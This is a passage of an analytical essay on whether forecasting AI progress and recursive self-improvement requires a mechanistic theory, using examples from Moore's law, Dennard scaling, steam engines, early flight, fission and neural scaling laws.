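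A model known to be false can even predict better than the true one. Suppose that the average heights of adults in two towns differ by 2 cm, and that heights within each town have a standard deviation of 10 cm. A statistician measures five people in each town to estimate each town's average. Under the true model, in which the towns differ, she uses a separate average for each, and her expected squared error is 10²/5 = 20. Under a false model, in which the towns are the same, she pools all ten people. Pooling puts each estimate off by 1 cm on average, which adds 1² = 1 to the expected squared error, but the random error falls to 10²/10 = 10. The total is 11, compared with 20 for the true model. The two models have equal error at 50 people per town. With 500 per town, the true model is far better, with an error of 0.2 against 1.1.

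Forecasters of AI progress have few data points, since companies release only a few leading models a year, and benchmark scores are noisy. Even if researchers had a true theory of how AI systems improve, it might contain so many unknown quantities to estimate from this data that a crude trend line would forecast better for years.

However, the false model predicts better only while the difference it ignores stays small. If the gap between the towns grew to 20 cm, the pooled estimate's expected squared error would rise to 110, while that of the separate averages would stay at 20. This is the danger described in premise 2b, that a shortcut stops working when the conditions behind it change.

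The barometer has the same weakness. If a climber carries one up a mountain, the reading falls although no storm is coming. Someone who knew only the correlation would expect rain, but someone who knew that the instrument responds to the weight of the air above it would not. Douglas argues that causal explanations are useful because they help us work out what will happen in new contexts. I think this is the best argument for premise 2b.

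Still, the climber only has to know what the reading depends on and that altitude changes it, not how storms form. So 2b is too strong if it requires a full mechanistic account whenever conditions change.

Explanations also need testing before anyone relies on them. Douglas cites work by the philosopher J. D. Trout, who argues that the feeling of understanding can come from hindsight and overconfidence. Once something has happened, we accept a story about it that we would never have come up with beforehand. Douglas recommends drawing new predictions from the explanation and checking them. By that standard, a detailed story about how an AI system would redesign itself deserves no more trust than a trend line until some of its predictions have come true.

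### Popper's argument and Deutsch's use of it

Weather and heights may be poor guides to this dispute, because AI progress consists largely of discoveries. Karl Popper argued that discoveries are a special case. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was the belief that a science of history could predict its future course, and the argument in the preface goes as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
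2. No rational or scientific method can predict how our knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no science of history that predicts events as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism, which aims at such a science, fails.

The first step is hard to deny and the last three add little, so the argument depends almost entirely on the second. The philosopher Richard McDonough explains the reasoning behind it roughly as follows: to predict new knowledge, one would have to know something before coming to know it. If a physicist in 1900 had written down the theory of nuclear fission with good reasons to believe it, she would have made the discovery then, and it would no longer have been in the future.

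David Deutsch uses nearly the same example. He told the interviewer Joe Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, that nobody forecasting energy production in 1900 could have included nuclear power. Even a forecaster who had learned of it by magic might have wrongly predicted that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming, because he would not have foreseen the environmental movement that turned people against it.

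Deutsch accepts predictions that rest on good explanations and rejects the rest as prophecy. We can predict the orbit of Mars because we have a good theory of orbits and good reasons to think that people won't move the planet soon. He applies the same standard to probabilities. He accepts a probability that an asteroid from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth, because astronomers can calculate it, but he says that nobody knows the probability for objects from the distant Oort cloud.

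He applies this to AI by adding that AGI requires a new explanation of how people create explanations. In a talk summarised in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and Its Risks*, he also held that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. Combined with Popper's second step, this gives the argument that nobody can have the missing explanation before somebody thinks of it, so nobody can use benchmark scores to predict when it will be found.

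The talk also included the claim that there is no sign that AGI is imminent. That may be true, but it is weak evidence that AGI is far off if what is missing is an idea that nobody can foresee.

*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a forum post by a former believer in those arguments, criticizes *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid self-improvement. The post starts from Popper's point that nobody can deduce the content of tomorrow's discoveries from today's knowledge, and concludes that any attempt to specify the trajectory of scientific or technological advance is prophecy, however statistical it looks. This doesn't follow, because a forecast can describe how fast discoveries arrive without describing any of them.

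### The number of deaths and the names of the dead

An insurer can predict the total number of deaths among her customers accurately while knowing almost nothing about the individual cases. If she has 100,000 customers, each with an independent 1% chance of dying in the coming year, she can expect about 1,000 deaths, with a 95% chance that the total will fall between roughly 940 and 1,060. But if she predicts that a particular customer will die, she has a 99% chance of being wrong.

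Her forecast rests on what Hempel and Oppenheim call a statistical law, which gives the percentage of cases of a certain kind in which an event occurs. Physicists also use such laws. Under quantum mechanics, no one can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can predict very accurately how many atoms in a gram will decay in an hour.

Popper's contradiction doesn't arise for forecasts of this kind. Someone can predict that researchers will halve the compute needed for a given task within a year without knowing what methods they will use. The 700-fold fall in the training compute needed to match GPT-2 came from many separate improvements, and a forecaster could have extrapolated the early part of that trend without knowing what the later improvements would be.

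Sceptics also rely on rates of discovery. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If so, research effort has to grow by about 5.5% a year just to keep progress steady. This figure includes no prediction of what anyone will discover. If Popper's argument ruled out forecasts of the rate of discovery, it would also stop sceptics from predicting that ideas will keep getting harder to find.

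In 1983 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who helped popularise the idea of a technological singularity, made the kind of forecast an insurer makes. According to Fisher and Severini, he was more certain that the singularity would come than of how it would happen, and he thought the details were "not important". The inventor Ray Kurzweil later argued that each technology eventually levels off, but that new ones replace the old so regularly that progress as a whole stays exponential. Neither man had to know what the next technology would be, and Popper's argument is no objection to that.

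Forecasters of rates can be faulted for the quality of their evidence, since such forecasts have often failed. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and concluded that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, forecast too little growth. He fitted an S-shaped curve to early data on internet adoption and expected use to level off at around 72%, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and still rising. Modis had said that his forecast was only notional. Both men could forecast a rate without knowing what would be invented, but the curves they chose didn't hold.

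### When the process is new and happens once

The insurer relies on records of a great many earlier deaths among people much like her customers, not on a theory of ageing. She also has reason to think that the causes of death change slowly. Deutsch could fairly call this an explanation of why her method works, but it is much less than a mechanistic account of death.

Suppose she now has to insure the first people to settle on Mars. Her tables describe people on Earth, and she has no earlier settlers to count. She could still reason from what she knows about radiation, accidents and the distance to the nearest hospital, and she would charge a high premium because the range of possible outcomes is so wide. Some causal knowledge would help her a lot, as 2b predicts. But she would look for it in engineering and medicine, and she would give an estimate without waiting for biologists to develop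 a complete theory of life.

A life insurer forecasts deaths by averaging over many customers, which works well only if one customer's death has little to do with another's. Suppose that in one year out of ten an epidemic doubles everybody's risk. An insurer with 100,000 customers then faces about 1,000 deaths in an ordinary year and 2,000 in a bad one. Expanding to a million customers doesn't help, because a bad year still brings twice as many deaths, 20,000 instead of 10,000. AI discoveries are linked in a similar way, since a single method can speed up many later projects and a shortage of chips can slow them all. Counting more discoveries is therefore less certain to improve a forecast than counting more customers whose deaths are independent.

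If Deutsch is right that AGI depends on one missing idea, forecasting it is harder, because it is like predicting when one particular person will die. Nobody has a record of comparable ideas from which to estimate how often they arrive. If we knew that they arrived once every 50 years on average, for example, we could put the chance of getting one in the next five years at about 10%. If progress instead comes from thousands of modest improvements to software, data and experiments, forecasters have many more cases to which they can apply the insurer's approach. We can't tell from Popper's argument which of these views is right, because that depends on how AI research proceeds.

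Recursive self-improvement is also less of a single event than a Mars landing. AI systems are taking over research work gradually, and each generation of models gives forecasters another observation. But successive generations differ in the share of the research that AI systems do, which is the difference that matters for the forecast. Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique. To deal with it, a forecaster has to find out what the old rate of progress depended on, such as the number of researchers, the supply of chips and the time an experiment takes, and then ask which of these factors AI systems would change.

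## What theory does in engineering forecasts

Engineers often forecast a technology's progress without a full explanation of why it improves, and researchers have checked how well such forecasts do. The best-known example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. Putting more components on a chip made each component cheaper, until so many chips came out faulty that the saving disappeared. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put the cheapest size at 50 components and estimated that it had roughly doubled every year. He expected this to continue for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. As a formula, this is

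N(t) = N(0) × 2^(t/d)

where N is the number of components, t is the time in years and d is the doubling time, here one year. His line ran through only five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

Moore also looked for anything that might stop the trend. He calculated that 65,000 components would fit into about a quarter of a square inch, and argued that heat would not be a problem because smaller circuits could run faster on the same power per unit area.

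Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the trend into its causes. The number of components per chip had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from "cleverness" in design, largely from wasting less of the chip's surface. The newest memory chips had so little wasted space that Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that by the end of the decade the number of components per chip would double about every two years.

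Moore's figures support this. A 640-fold increase over 16 years is a doubling every 1.7 years, roughly the pace the trend would keep without cleverness. The correction was large, because doubling every year instead of every two years gives a total 32 times as large after ten years. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the two-year version as accurate. Moore made the correction by finding out what the old rate depended on, without needing a theory of how engineers have ideas.

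Wright's law is older and relates cost to experience. In 1936 Theodore Wright found that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a fixed share with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number built so far:

cost = B × x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, and B and w are constants. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the cost falls by 20% if w is 0.32. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design. Later researchers applied his formula to whole technologies, including new designs.

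In the generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time: cost = B × e^(−mt). Progress then depends only on the date, while under Wright's law it depends on how much has been produced.

### Testing the laws on the past

For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected 10 to 39 years of cost and production records for each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They compared six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past date and checking its forecasts against what happened afterwards.

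Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Another formula combined the two, making cost depend on both time and experience. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. As with the two towns in the last section, a formula that allows for more causes can predict worse when there is little data.

The two laws have very different meanings but perform almost equally well. Nagy and colleagues confirmed Devendra Sahal's explanation that the laws are equivalent if production grows exponentially. For example, the production of solar panels was doubling roughly every three years while their cost was falling by about 10% a year. Over three years the cost fell by about 26%, so we can describe the same history as a fall of 10% a year or 26% per doubling of production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*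 (2017) shows that when one law forecasts too much progress, the other usually does too, and by a similar amount.

Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts if production growth changes. If solar production started to double every 18 months, Moore's law would still predict that costs fall about 10% a year, but Wright's law would predict about 18%. After ten years, the cost would be 37% of its starting level under Moore's law and 14% under Wright's. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases in which production growth changed to say which forecast to trust.

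### A solar forecast with an error bar

A trend is much more useful to a forecaster who knows how wrong it is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out with a simple model. If y is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, then

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The shocks accumulate: if a shortage pushes up the price this year, next year's fall starts from the higher price.

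To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the average of the last m yearly changes and continue at that rate from the latest cost. Their forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive in each of the τ years, and together they have a variance of K²τ. The estimated drift will also be a little off. As an average of m noisy changes, it has a variance of K²/m, and an error in a yearly rate grows τ times larger over τ years, which adds K²τ²/m. The expected squared error is therefore

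K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The two parts are equal when τ = m, that is, when the forecaster looks as far ahead as her data go back. Beyond that point, most of the uncertainty is about the trend.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They made 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. To account for this, they let each shock partly carry over into the following year with a weight θ, and a value of 0.63 gave a good match at all horizons. They chose that value to fit these same errors, so the match is weaker evidence than a fresh prediction would be, although one value had to fit 20 different horizons.

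The choice of technologies is a more serious weakness. Farmer and Lafond selected the 53 by looking at each technology's full record, which a forecaster in the past couldn't have seen. This excluded nuclear power, which became more expensive. Their error bars may therefore be too narrow for a technology that could stop improving. Even among the 53, progress was slightly slower than predicted at the longest horizons.

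The solar panel data contain 33 yearly changes in log cost, with a drift of −0.10 and a standard deviation, K, of 0.15. A panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. At the same drift, the cost 17 years later, in 2030, would be 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15 per watt. With independent shocks, the expected squared error would be 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33), or about 0.58. If shocks carry over from one year to the next, it rises to about 1.07, a standard deviation of about 1.03 on the log scale.

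The 95% range for 2030 then runs from about 2 cents to about $1.13. The probability of a price above the 2013 level is about 5%, because that level is 1.7/1.03, or about 1.65, standard deviations above the forecast. If Farmer and Lafond had ignored what they had learned about shocks from other technologies, they would have put this probability at about 1%.

The forecast passes all three tests of credibility even though the calculation doesn't describe how a solar cell works. The strong form of premise 2 is therefore false, at least for ordinary technologies. Knowing the mechanism also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Physicists understand nuclear fission very well, but Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

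A critic can reply that AI is not an ordinary technology. These records show the cost of a fairly stable unit, such as a watt of capacity, and the ECI has no such unit. Algorithmic efficiency is closer to having one, because compute costs money. The fastest of the 53 technologies, DNA sequencing, improved by a factor of about 2.3 a year, close to the 2.5 for matching GPT-2, and it also had the largest yearly shocks. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also tend to be less predictable, so a forecast of AI progress from a few years of data should have a very wide error bar.

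### Three jobs for a theory

A theory can still do three things that a trend can't: put an upper limit on progress, show the range over which a regularity holds, and predict the effect of a change that nobody has tried.

Coal power has a ceiling of this kind. A typical plant turns about a third of the energy in its fuel into electricity. Farmer and Lafond consider doubling that efficiency, which they call spectacular. The plant would need half as much coal, but fuel is only about 40% of the cost of coal power, so the total cost would fall by just 20%. Decades of steady improvement in efficiency would not show where it must stop. The limit comes from the conservation of energy and from Carnot's stricter limit on heat engines.

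A forecaster without a theory can estimate the ceiling from the point where growth starts to slow, but this is risky, as Modis found when he put the ceiling for internet use at 72%. A known ceiling matters only if progress is approaching it. In 1975 Moore thought that the gains from clever design were nearly exhausted but that line widths were still far from the limits set by the size of atoms, so he predicted a slowdown only in the gains from design.

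The range over which a regularity holds is harder to find, because a formula can fit every measurement so far and still fail just beyond them. This is a current concern about neural scaling laws. The solar example shows why it is hard to predict the effects of untried changes. Past data fit both Moore's law and Wright's law, so to choose between them when production speeds up, we need to know why costs fall.

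### Dennard scaling

The history of the transistor is a good test of how much a theory adds, because a theory explained part of a famous trend and later stopped working. The transistors in most chips are switches in which a voltage on the gate lets current flow through a channel. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen et al., 1974) showed how to shrink them. Dennard (1981) recalled that the group at IBM wanted to be ready for potential advances in printing circuit patterns.

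Their rule was to divide every dimension and every voltage by the same number, κ, and to multiply the concentration of added impurities in the silicon by κ. The electric field inside the transistor then stays the same, because both the voltage and the distance over which it acts have shrunk by κ. The rest follows in a few steps:

- The current falls by κ, and so does the capacitance, which is the charge the circuit stores per volt.
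- The time to switch is voltage × capacitance / current. All three fall by κ, so the circuit switches κ times faster.
- The power each circuit uses is voltage × current, which falls by κ². Its area also falls by κ², so the power per unit area stays the same.

With κ = 5, a chip could hold 25 times as many transistors in the same area, each switching five times as fast, without getting any hotter. Moore had claimed something like this in 1965, and Dennard and colleagues now explained it. They also built transistors at both sizes. Once they allowed for the factor of five in voltage and current, the measurements matched closely, although charge moved about 10% less easily in the smaller devices.

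The theory also predicted a bottleneck. Shrinking a wire makes it shorter but also thinner, so its resistance rises, and a signal takes as long to get through as before. Before anyone built a chip with the smaller wires, a forecaster could have calculated that if a circuit spent 90% of its time on switching and 10% on waiting for wires, transistors five times faster would make the whole circuit only about 3.6 times faster.

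When the gate voltage drops below the threshold at which a transistor turns on, the current falls off exponentially instead of stopping at once. How steeply it falls depends on the temperature and not on the transistor's size, so shrinking transistors did not make it steeper. Suppose the current falls tenfold for every 0.1 volts. With a threshold of 0.8 volts, a switched-off transistor leaks a hundred-millionth of the current that flows at the threshold. Halving all voltages raises this to a ten-thousandth, which is still tiny, and halving them again raises it to a hundredth. In a chip with a billion transistors, that is too much leakage, so designers had to stop lowering the voltage.

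Dennard and colleagues left this leakage out of their calculation of power, but they warned in 1974 that behaviour below the threshold "does not scale as desired", and they were particularly worried about memory chips. The claim in Semiconductor Engineering's *Dennard's Law* that their paper ignored leakage is therefore unfair. They didn't, however, estimate when it would become a problem for other chips. Leakage power eventually approached the same order of magnitude as switching power, and the chip company Rambus dates the breakdown of Dennard scaling to around 2005–2007. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) updated the theory for a supply voltage that no longer falls.

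At a constant voltage, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of κ, while the number of transistors per unit area still rises by κ². Doubling the number of transistors in an area, which takes a κ of about 1.4, therefore raises the power by about 40% at the same switching speed, and doubles it if the transistors also switch 1.4 times as fast. Chip makers responded by largely giving up on faster clock speeds, but they kept adding transistors with the help of new materials and new gate shapes.

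The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law couldn't have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because chips would have melted. This is plausible for the years up to 2005, but the number of transistors kept rising afterwards.

Someone who extrapolated both transistor counts and clock speeds in 2000 would have been right about transistor counts and badly wrong about clock speeds. Both trends had lasted for decades, so their records gave little reason to trust one more than the other. Dennard's theory did give a reason, because it showed that faster switching at constant power depended on falling voltages. But someone who relied on the theory alone might have expected transistor counts to stall too, which they didn't. The theory covered one way of making better chips and couldn't be used to predict what would replace it.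 *The real cost of sequencing* explains long trends of this kind much as Kurzweil did, by the arrival of new technologies as old ones level off.

Moore's law also depended on things outside physics. According to *The real cost of sequencing*, the chip industry used the law to plan its research, which helped make the forecast true. Under Rock's law, another rule of thumb, the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. A formula that contains only time leaves out this spending, so extrapolating from it assumes that the spending will keep growing.

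Dennard and colleagues also used a fairly narrow theory. Understanding the electrical behaviour of one component was enough for them to predict how chips would respond to a change of scale, without a general theory of computation or technological progress. Like the climber's barometer, this example counts against premise 2b, since a forecaster may only need to understand the part of the process that limits its speed.

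### What forecasts of self-improvement need

How much theory a forecaster needs depends on which of the five claims she is making. To claim that AI systems could do AI research, she only has to show that nothing limits them to below the level of human researchers. Deutsch's argument that a computer can emulate any physical object shows this, if it is sound. Someone who claims that AI systems could not do AI research needs a theory that establishes such a limit, and nobody has one.

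Whether recursive self-improvement will happen depends largely on investors and governments. There is no precedent for how they would respond to automated research, so theory could help predict their response, but that theory would be about economics or politics, not general intelligence.

Forecasting a date requires a trend that holds for long enough. Farmer and Lafond show how to calculate when a technology that is getting cheaper will overtake one that isn't. They imagine a rival that costs a third as much as solar in 2013 and doesn't get cheaper on average. If solar's cost falls 10% a year, it catches up after about 11 years, in 2024. But even if the rival's cost stays exactly constant, solar has a 10% chance of being cheaper by 2018 and only a 78% chance by 2033, according to their formula. The date is very uncertain even though the method assumes that the trend will continue.

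A forecaster could try to predict when research will become automatable in the same way, since that also depends on a comparison of costs. She would need to measure what a comparable piece of research costs when AI systems do it and when people do. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, are a step in that direction. She would also need some reason to think that the trend will hold until the two costs cross. That assumption is easier to defend if people still do most of the research until then, because the process behind the trend won't have changed much.

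Forecasts of speed after that point depend most on predicting the effect of an untried change. A forecaster has to know how much faster research goes when AI systems supply more of the labour, and what happens to the parts they don't speed up, such as experiments that take a fixed time. Those parts are like the wires in Dennard's circuits. Past trends alone can't settle this if labour, chips and spending all grew together, just as solar data couldn't separate the effects of time and experience. But as with the transistor, the theory she needs may be a narrow one, about how research depends on its inputs.

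A theory of general intelligence would help most with claims about extent, where theory is needed mainly to set a ceiling on ability. Patel's forecast that AI will at least match the best human experts requires a ceiling no lower than their level, which their existence shows is physically possible. Good's forecast that machines will leave human intelligence "far behind" requires a much higher one. Physics limits how many operations a computer can perform, but we can't work out from those limits how much better a system would become at science or persuasion by performing more operations. A sceptic who expects progress to level off just above the human level also has to say where the ceiling is.

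## Technologies that ran ahead of their theory

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people can make something without understanding it has good historical precedents. But the theory requirement applies only to forecasting how fast a machine will improve, not to building it. For each technology, we can therefore ask separately whether people built it without a theory and whether anyone could forecast its progress without one.

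### Steam

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built an engine that pumped water out of a mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. In the 1760s James Watt realised that much of Newcomen's steam went into reheating the cold cylinder at every stroke, so he condensed the steam in a separate vessel. Both men knew some science, but neither had a theory of how heat produces work.

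Engineers measured an engine's efficiency by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot with a bushel of coal. William Pole's *A treatise on the Cornish pumping engine* gives an average duty of 5.59 million for 15 engines that John Smeaton assessed in 1769, and about 19.6 million for 17 of Watt's engines in Cornwall by 1793.

Cornish mines imported their coal by sea at high cost, and in 1811 the mine owners began publishing monthly performance figures for their engines. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* describes how engineers used these reports to identify the best designs and build on them. They got more work from the steam by raising its pressure and letting it expand in the cylinder. Between 1811 and 1840, the duty of the leading engines rose from about 20 million to about 90 million foot-pounds of work per bushel of coal.

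No accepted theory could explain why this saved so much coal. In 1838 G. H. Palmer used the caloric theory, which treats heat as an indestructible fluid, to calculate that no steam engine could exceed 44 million. Cornish engineers had reported much higher figures, so he concluded that their figures must be wrong. Trusting the monthly reports would have led him to the right answer, but he relied on a mistaken mechanistic theory.

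Sadi Carnot had found a better limit in 1824, although he also used the caloric theory. He imagined an ideal engine that could run backwards, using work to return heat from the condenser to the boiler. If another engine got more work from the same heat, it could drive the ideal one in reverse and have work left over for ever. Carnot took this to be impossible, so no engine can beat the ideal one between the same two temperatures. Around 1850 other physicists put his result into its modern form, in which the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

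1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero.

Suppose a boiler makes steam at 142°C, which takes a pressure of about 40 pounds per square inch above that of the atmosphere, and the condenser is at 40°C. These temperatures are 415 and 313 degrees above absolute zero, so the engine can turn at most 1 − 313/415, or about 25%, of the heat into work. A 94-pound bushel of good coal releases about 1,020 million foot-pounds of heat, so the highest possible duty is about 250 million foot-pounds per bushel.

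Duty grew by about 5% a year between 1811 and 1840. A forecaster who continued that trend would have predicted a duty above the ceiling by about 1860 and, before 1890, engines doing more work than all the heat in their coal could supply. She couldn't have found this ceiling in the monthly reports, or learned from them that it depends on temperature and that steam at 200°C would raise it to about 34%.

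Nuvolari finds diminishing returns after about 1846, when the engines were still well below Carnot's limit on efficiency, so that limit isn't what stopped the trend. A forecaster who knew Carnot's result could have ruled out the most extreme extrapolations, but couldn't have used it to predict when progress would slow.

### Flight

In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb made a simple theoretical argument against flying machines in *Is the Airship Coming?*. Doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so small machines have the advantage. Newcomb concluded that the first successful flying machine would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought that carrying a person would require some new metal or new force.

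Newcomb's scaling rule was correct. However, lift also grows with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can support itself by flying about 41% faster. If drag stays the same fraction of weight, it needs about 11 times the power, while Newcomb estimated that its engine would give between four and eight times as much. There is therefore a limit on size, but it depends on how much power an engine gives per pound, and Newcomb didn't calculate it.

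Wilbur and Orville Wright worked from measurements. Engineers at the time calculated lift as

lift = k × area × speed² × c

where c depends on the shape and angle of the wing and k is a constant for air. The usual value of k was 0.005, for pounds, square feet and miles per hour. When their 1901 glider gave much less lift than they expected, the Wrights built a small wind tunnel, tested up to 200 wing shapes and drew up their own tables. They also found that k was only about 0.0033.

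The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had about 510 square feet of wing. At 30 miles per hour and with a lift coefficient of 0.5, the corrected formula gives about 760 pounds of lift, roughly the weight of the machine with its pilot. The old constant would have given about 1,150 pounds.

The Wrights didn't need to know why a wing produces lift. Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowsky worked that out between 1902 and 1906 by relating lift to the circulation of air around the wing, and Ludwig Prandtl extended the theory to wings of finite length around 1918. In Prandtl's theory, the drag that comes with lift is at least c²/(πA), where c is now the modern lift coefficient and A is the ratio of a wing's length to its width. Raising A from 3 to 6 halves that minimum. The Wrights had already made roughly that change between their 1901 and 1902 gliders because long, narrow wings did better in the tunnel.

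The Wright brothers could forecast how a particular design would perform without a theory of wings, but they had no method for forecasting when people would fly. Wilbur admitted in 1908 that he had told his brother in 1901 that it would take 50 years, but they flew in 1903.

### Nuclear fission

Fission is the best historical case for requiring a theory. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that if some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, a reaction could grow on its own and release enormous energy. He didn't know which element would do this, or whether any would. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch then worked out that the uranium nucleus had split.

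The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* estimated how much of the rare isotope uranium-235 a bomb would need. Neutrons escape through the surface of the uranium, and in a small lump too many escape for the chain reaction to continue. Frisch and Peierls calculated that a sphere can sustain the reaction if its radius is at least 0.8 times the average distance a neutron travels before hitting a nucleus.

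That distance is 1/(nσ), where n is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre and σ is the target area each presents to a neutron. At their assumed density, n is about 3.8 × 10²². Nobody had measured σ for fast neutrons, so they assumed 10⁻²³ square centimetres. This gives a distance of 2.6 cm, a critical radius of 2.1 cm and a mass of about 600 grams.

The true critical mass for a bare sphere is about 50 kg. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) attributes the error to the assumed value of σ, but argues that the value was not unreasonable at the time. The error is large because the mass depends on the cube of the radius, so halving σ makes the critical mass eight times as large. Frisch and Peierls were still right that a bomb was feasible, and the Bodleian Libraries' *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, 1940, 1978-1995* credits their memorandum with a role in setting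 up the British and American bomb projects.

Frisch and Peierls could not have forecast the atomic bomb by extrapolating from the history of chemical explosives, because the fission of a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. But the theory they used was narrow. They needed to know how many neutrons each fission releases and how far the neutrons travel, but they didn't need to account for the forces that hold a nucleus together.

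Two years later Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago combined theory with a trend. They were stacking uranium and graphite in layers, and wanted to know when the pile would sustain a reaction. If each neutron leads to k new ones on average, a single neutron gives rise to a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons, counting itself. The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. A graph of neutron counts would therefore have risen slowly and then shot up. The team instead tracked the inverse, 1 − k, which shrinks towards zero much more evenly, and so predicted in advance which layer would be the critical one. They were extrapolating, but they needed the theory to choose what to extrapolate. If recursive self-improvement has a threshold like this, a forecaster who only plots capability scores may be plotting the wrong quantity.

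### The power law of loss against compute

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is the most relevant case because the forecasts are about systems built with it. People built these systems without a theory of why they work so well. It is less clear whether anyone can forecast their progress without such a theory, because some aspects of that progress have been much more predictable than others.

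A language model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and found that, when they divided the compute well between model size and training, the loss followed

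L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.05

Here C is the training compute in petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. At one petaflop-day, the formula gives a loss of 2.66, which means the model typically assigns the correct token a probability of about 7%. At 10,000 petaflop-days, the loss is 1.68 and the probability is about 19%.

Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much compute. The pattern held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and the shape of the network made little difference.

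Kaplan and colleagues also estimated where their formula would fail. A second power law described how loss falls with more data, and their recommended training runs increased the amount of data only slowly as compute grew. At about 10,000 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten, the compute formula predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed, so one of the two laws had to break by then. The loss also can't fall to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

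"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" acknowledged that there was no solid theoretical understanding of the laws it proposed, which made it "difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted". The paper compared them to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to its molecules. That law is very useful, but it fails when a gas is close to turning into a liquid, and nothing in the formula shows this.

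### Why the first fit misled

The first serious error concerned how to allocate compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute. By that rule, a developer with 100 times as much compute should make the model about 29 times larger and train it on only about 3.5 times as much data.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues tested this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by training over 400 models. They found that model size and training data should grow by the same factor, which is 10 in this example. They then trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and four times as much data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)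 puts the resulting rule of thumb at about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, and notes that Gopher and GPT-3 had only one or two.

There are two explanations of what went wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the error to extrapolating from early training, before the models had converged. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes it to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out the embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers, and studied mostly small models, where embeddings are a large share of the total.

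For example, a model with two layers and a width of 128, one of the smallest shapes used, has about 0.4 million parameters without embeddings and 7 million with them. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.47 billion without embeddings and 1.56 billion with them. The larger model is 3,750 times the size of the smaller one by the first count but only 224 times by the second. A rule fitted to the first count therefore makes the best model size appear to grow much faster than it does.

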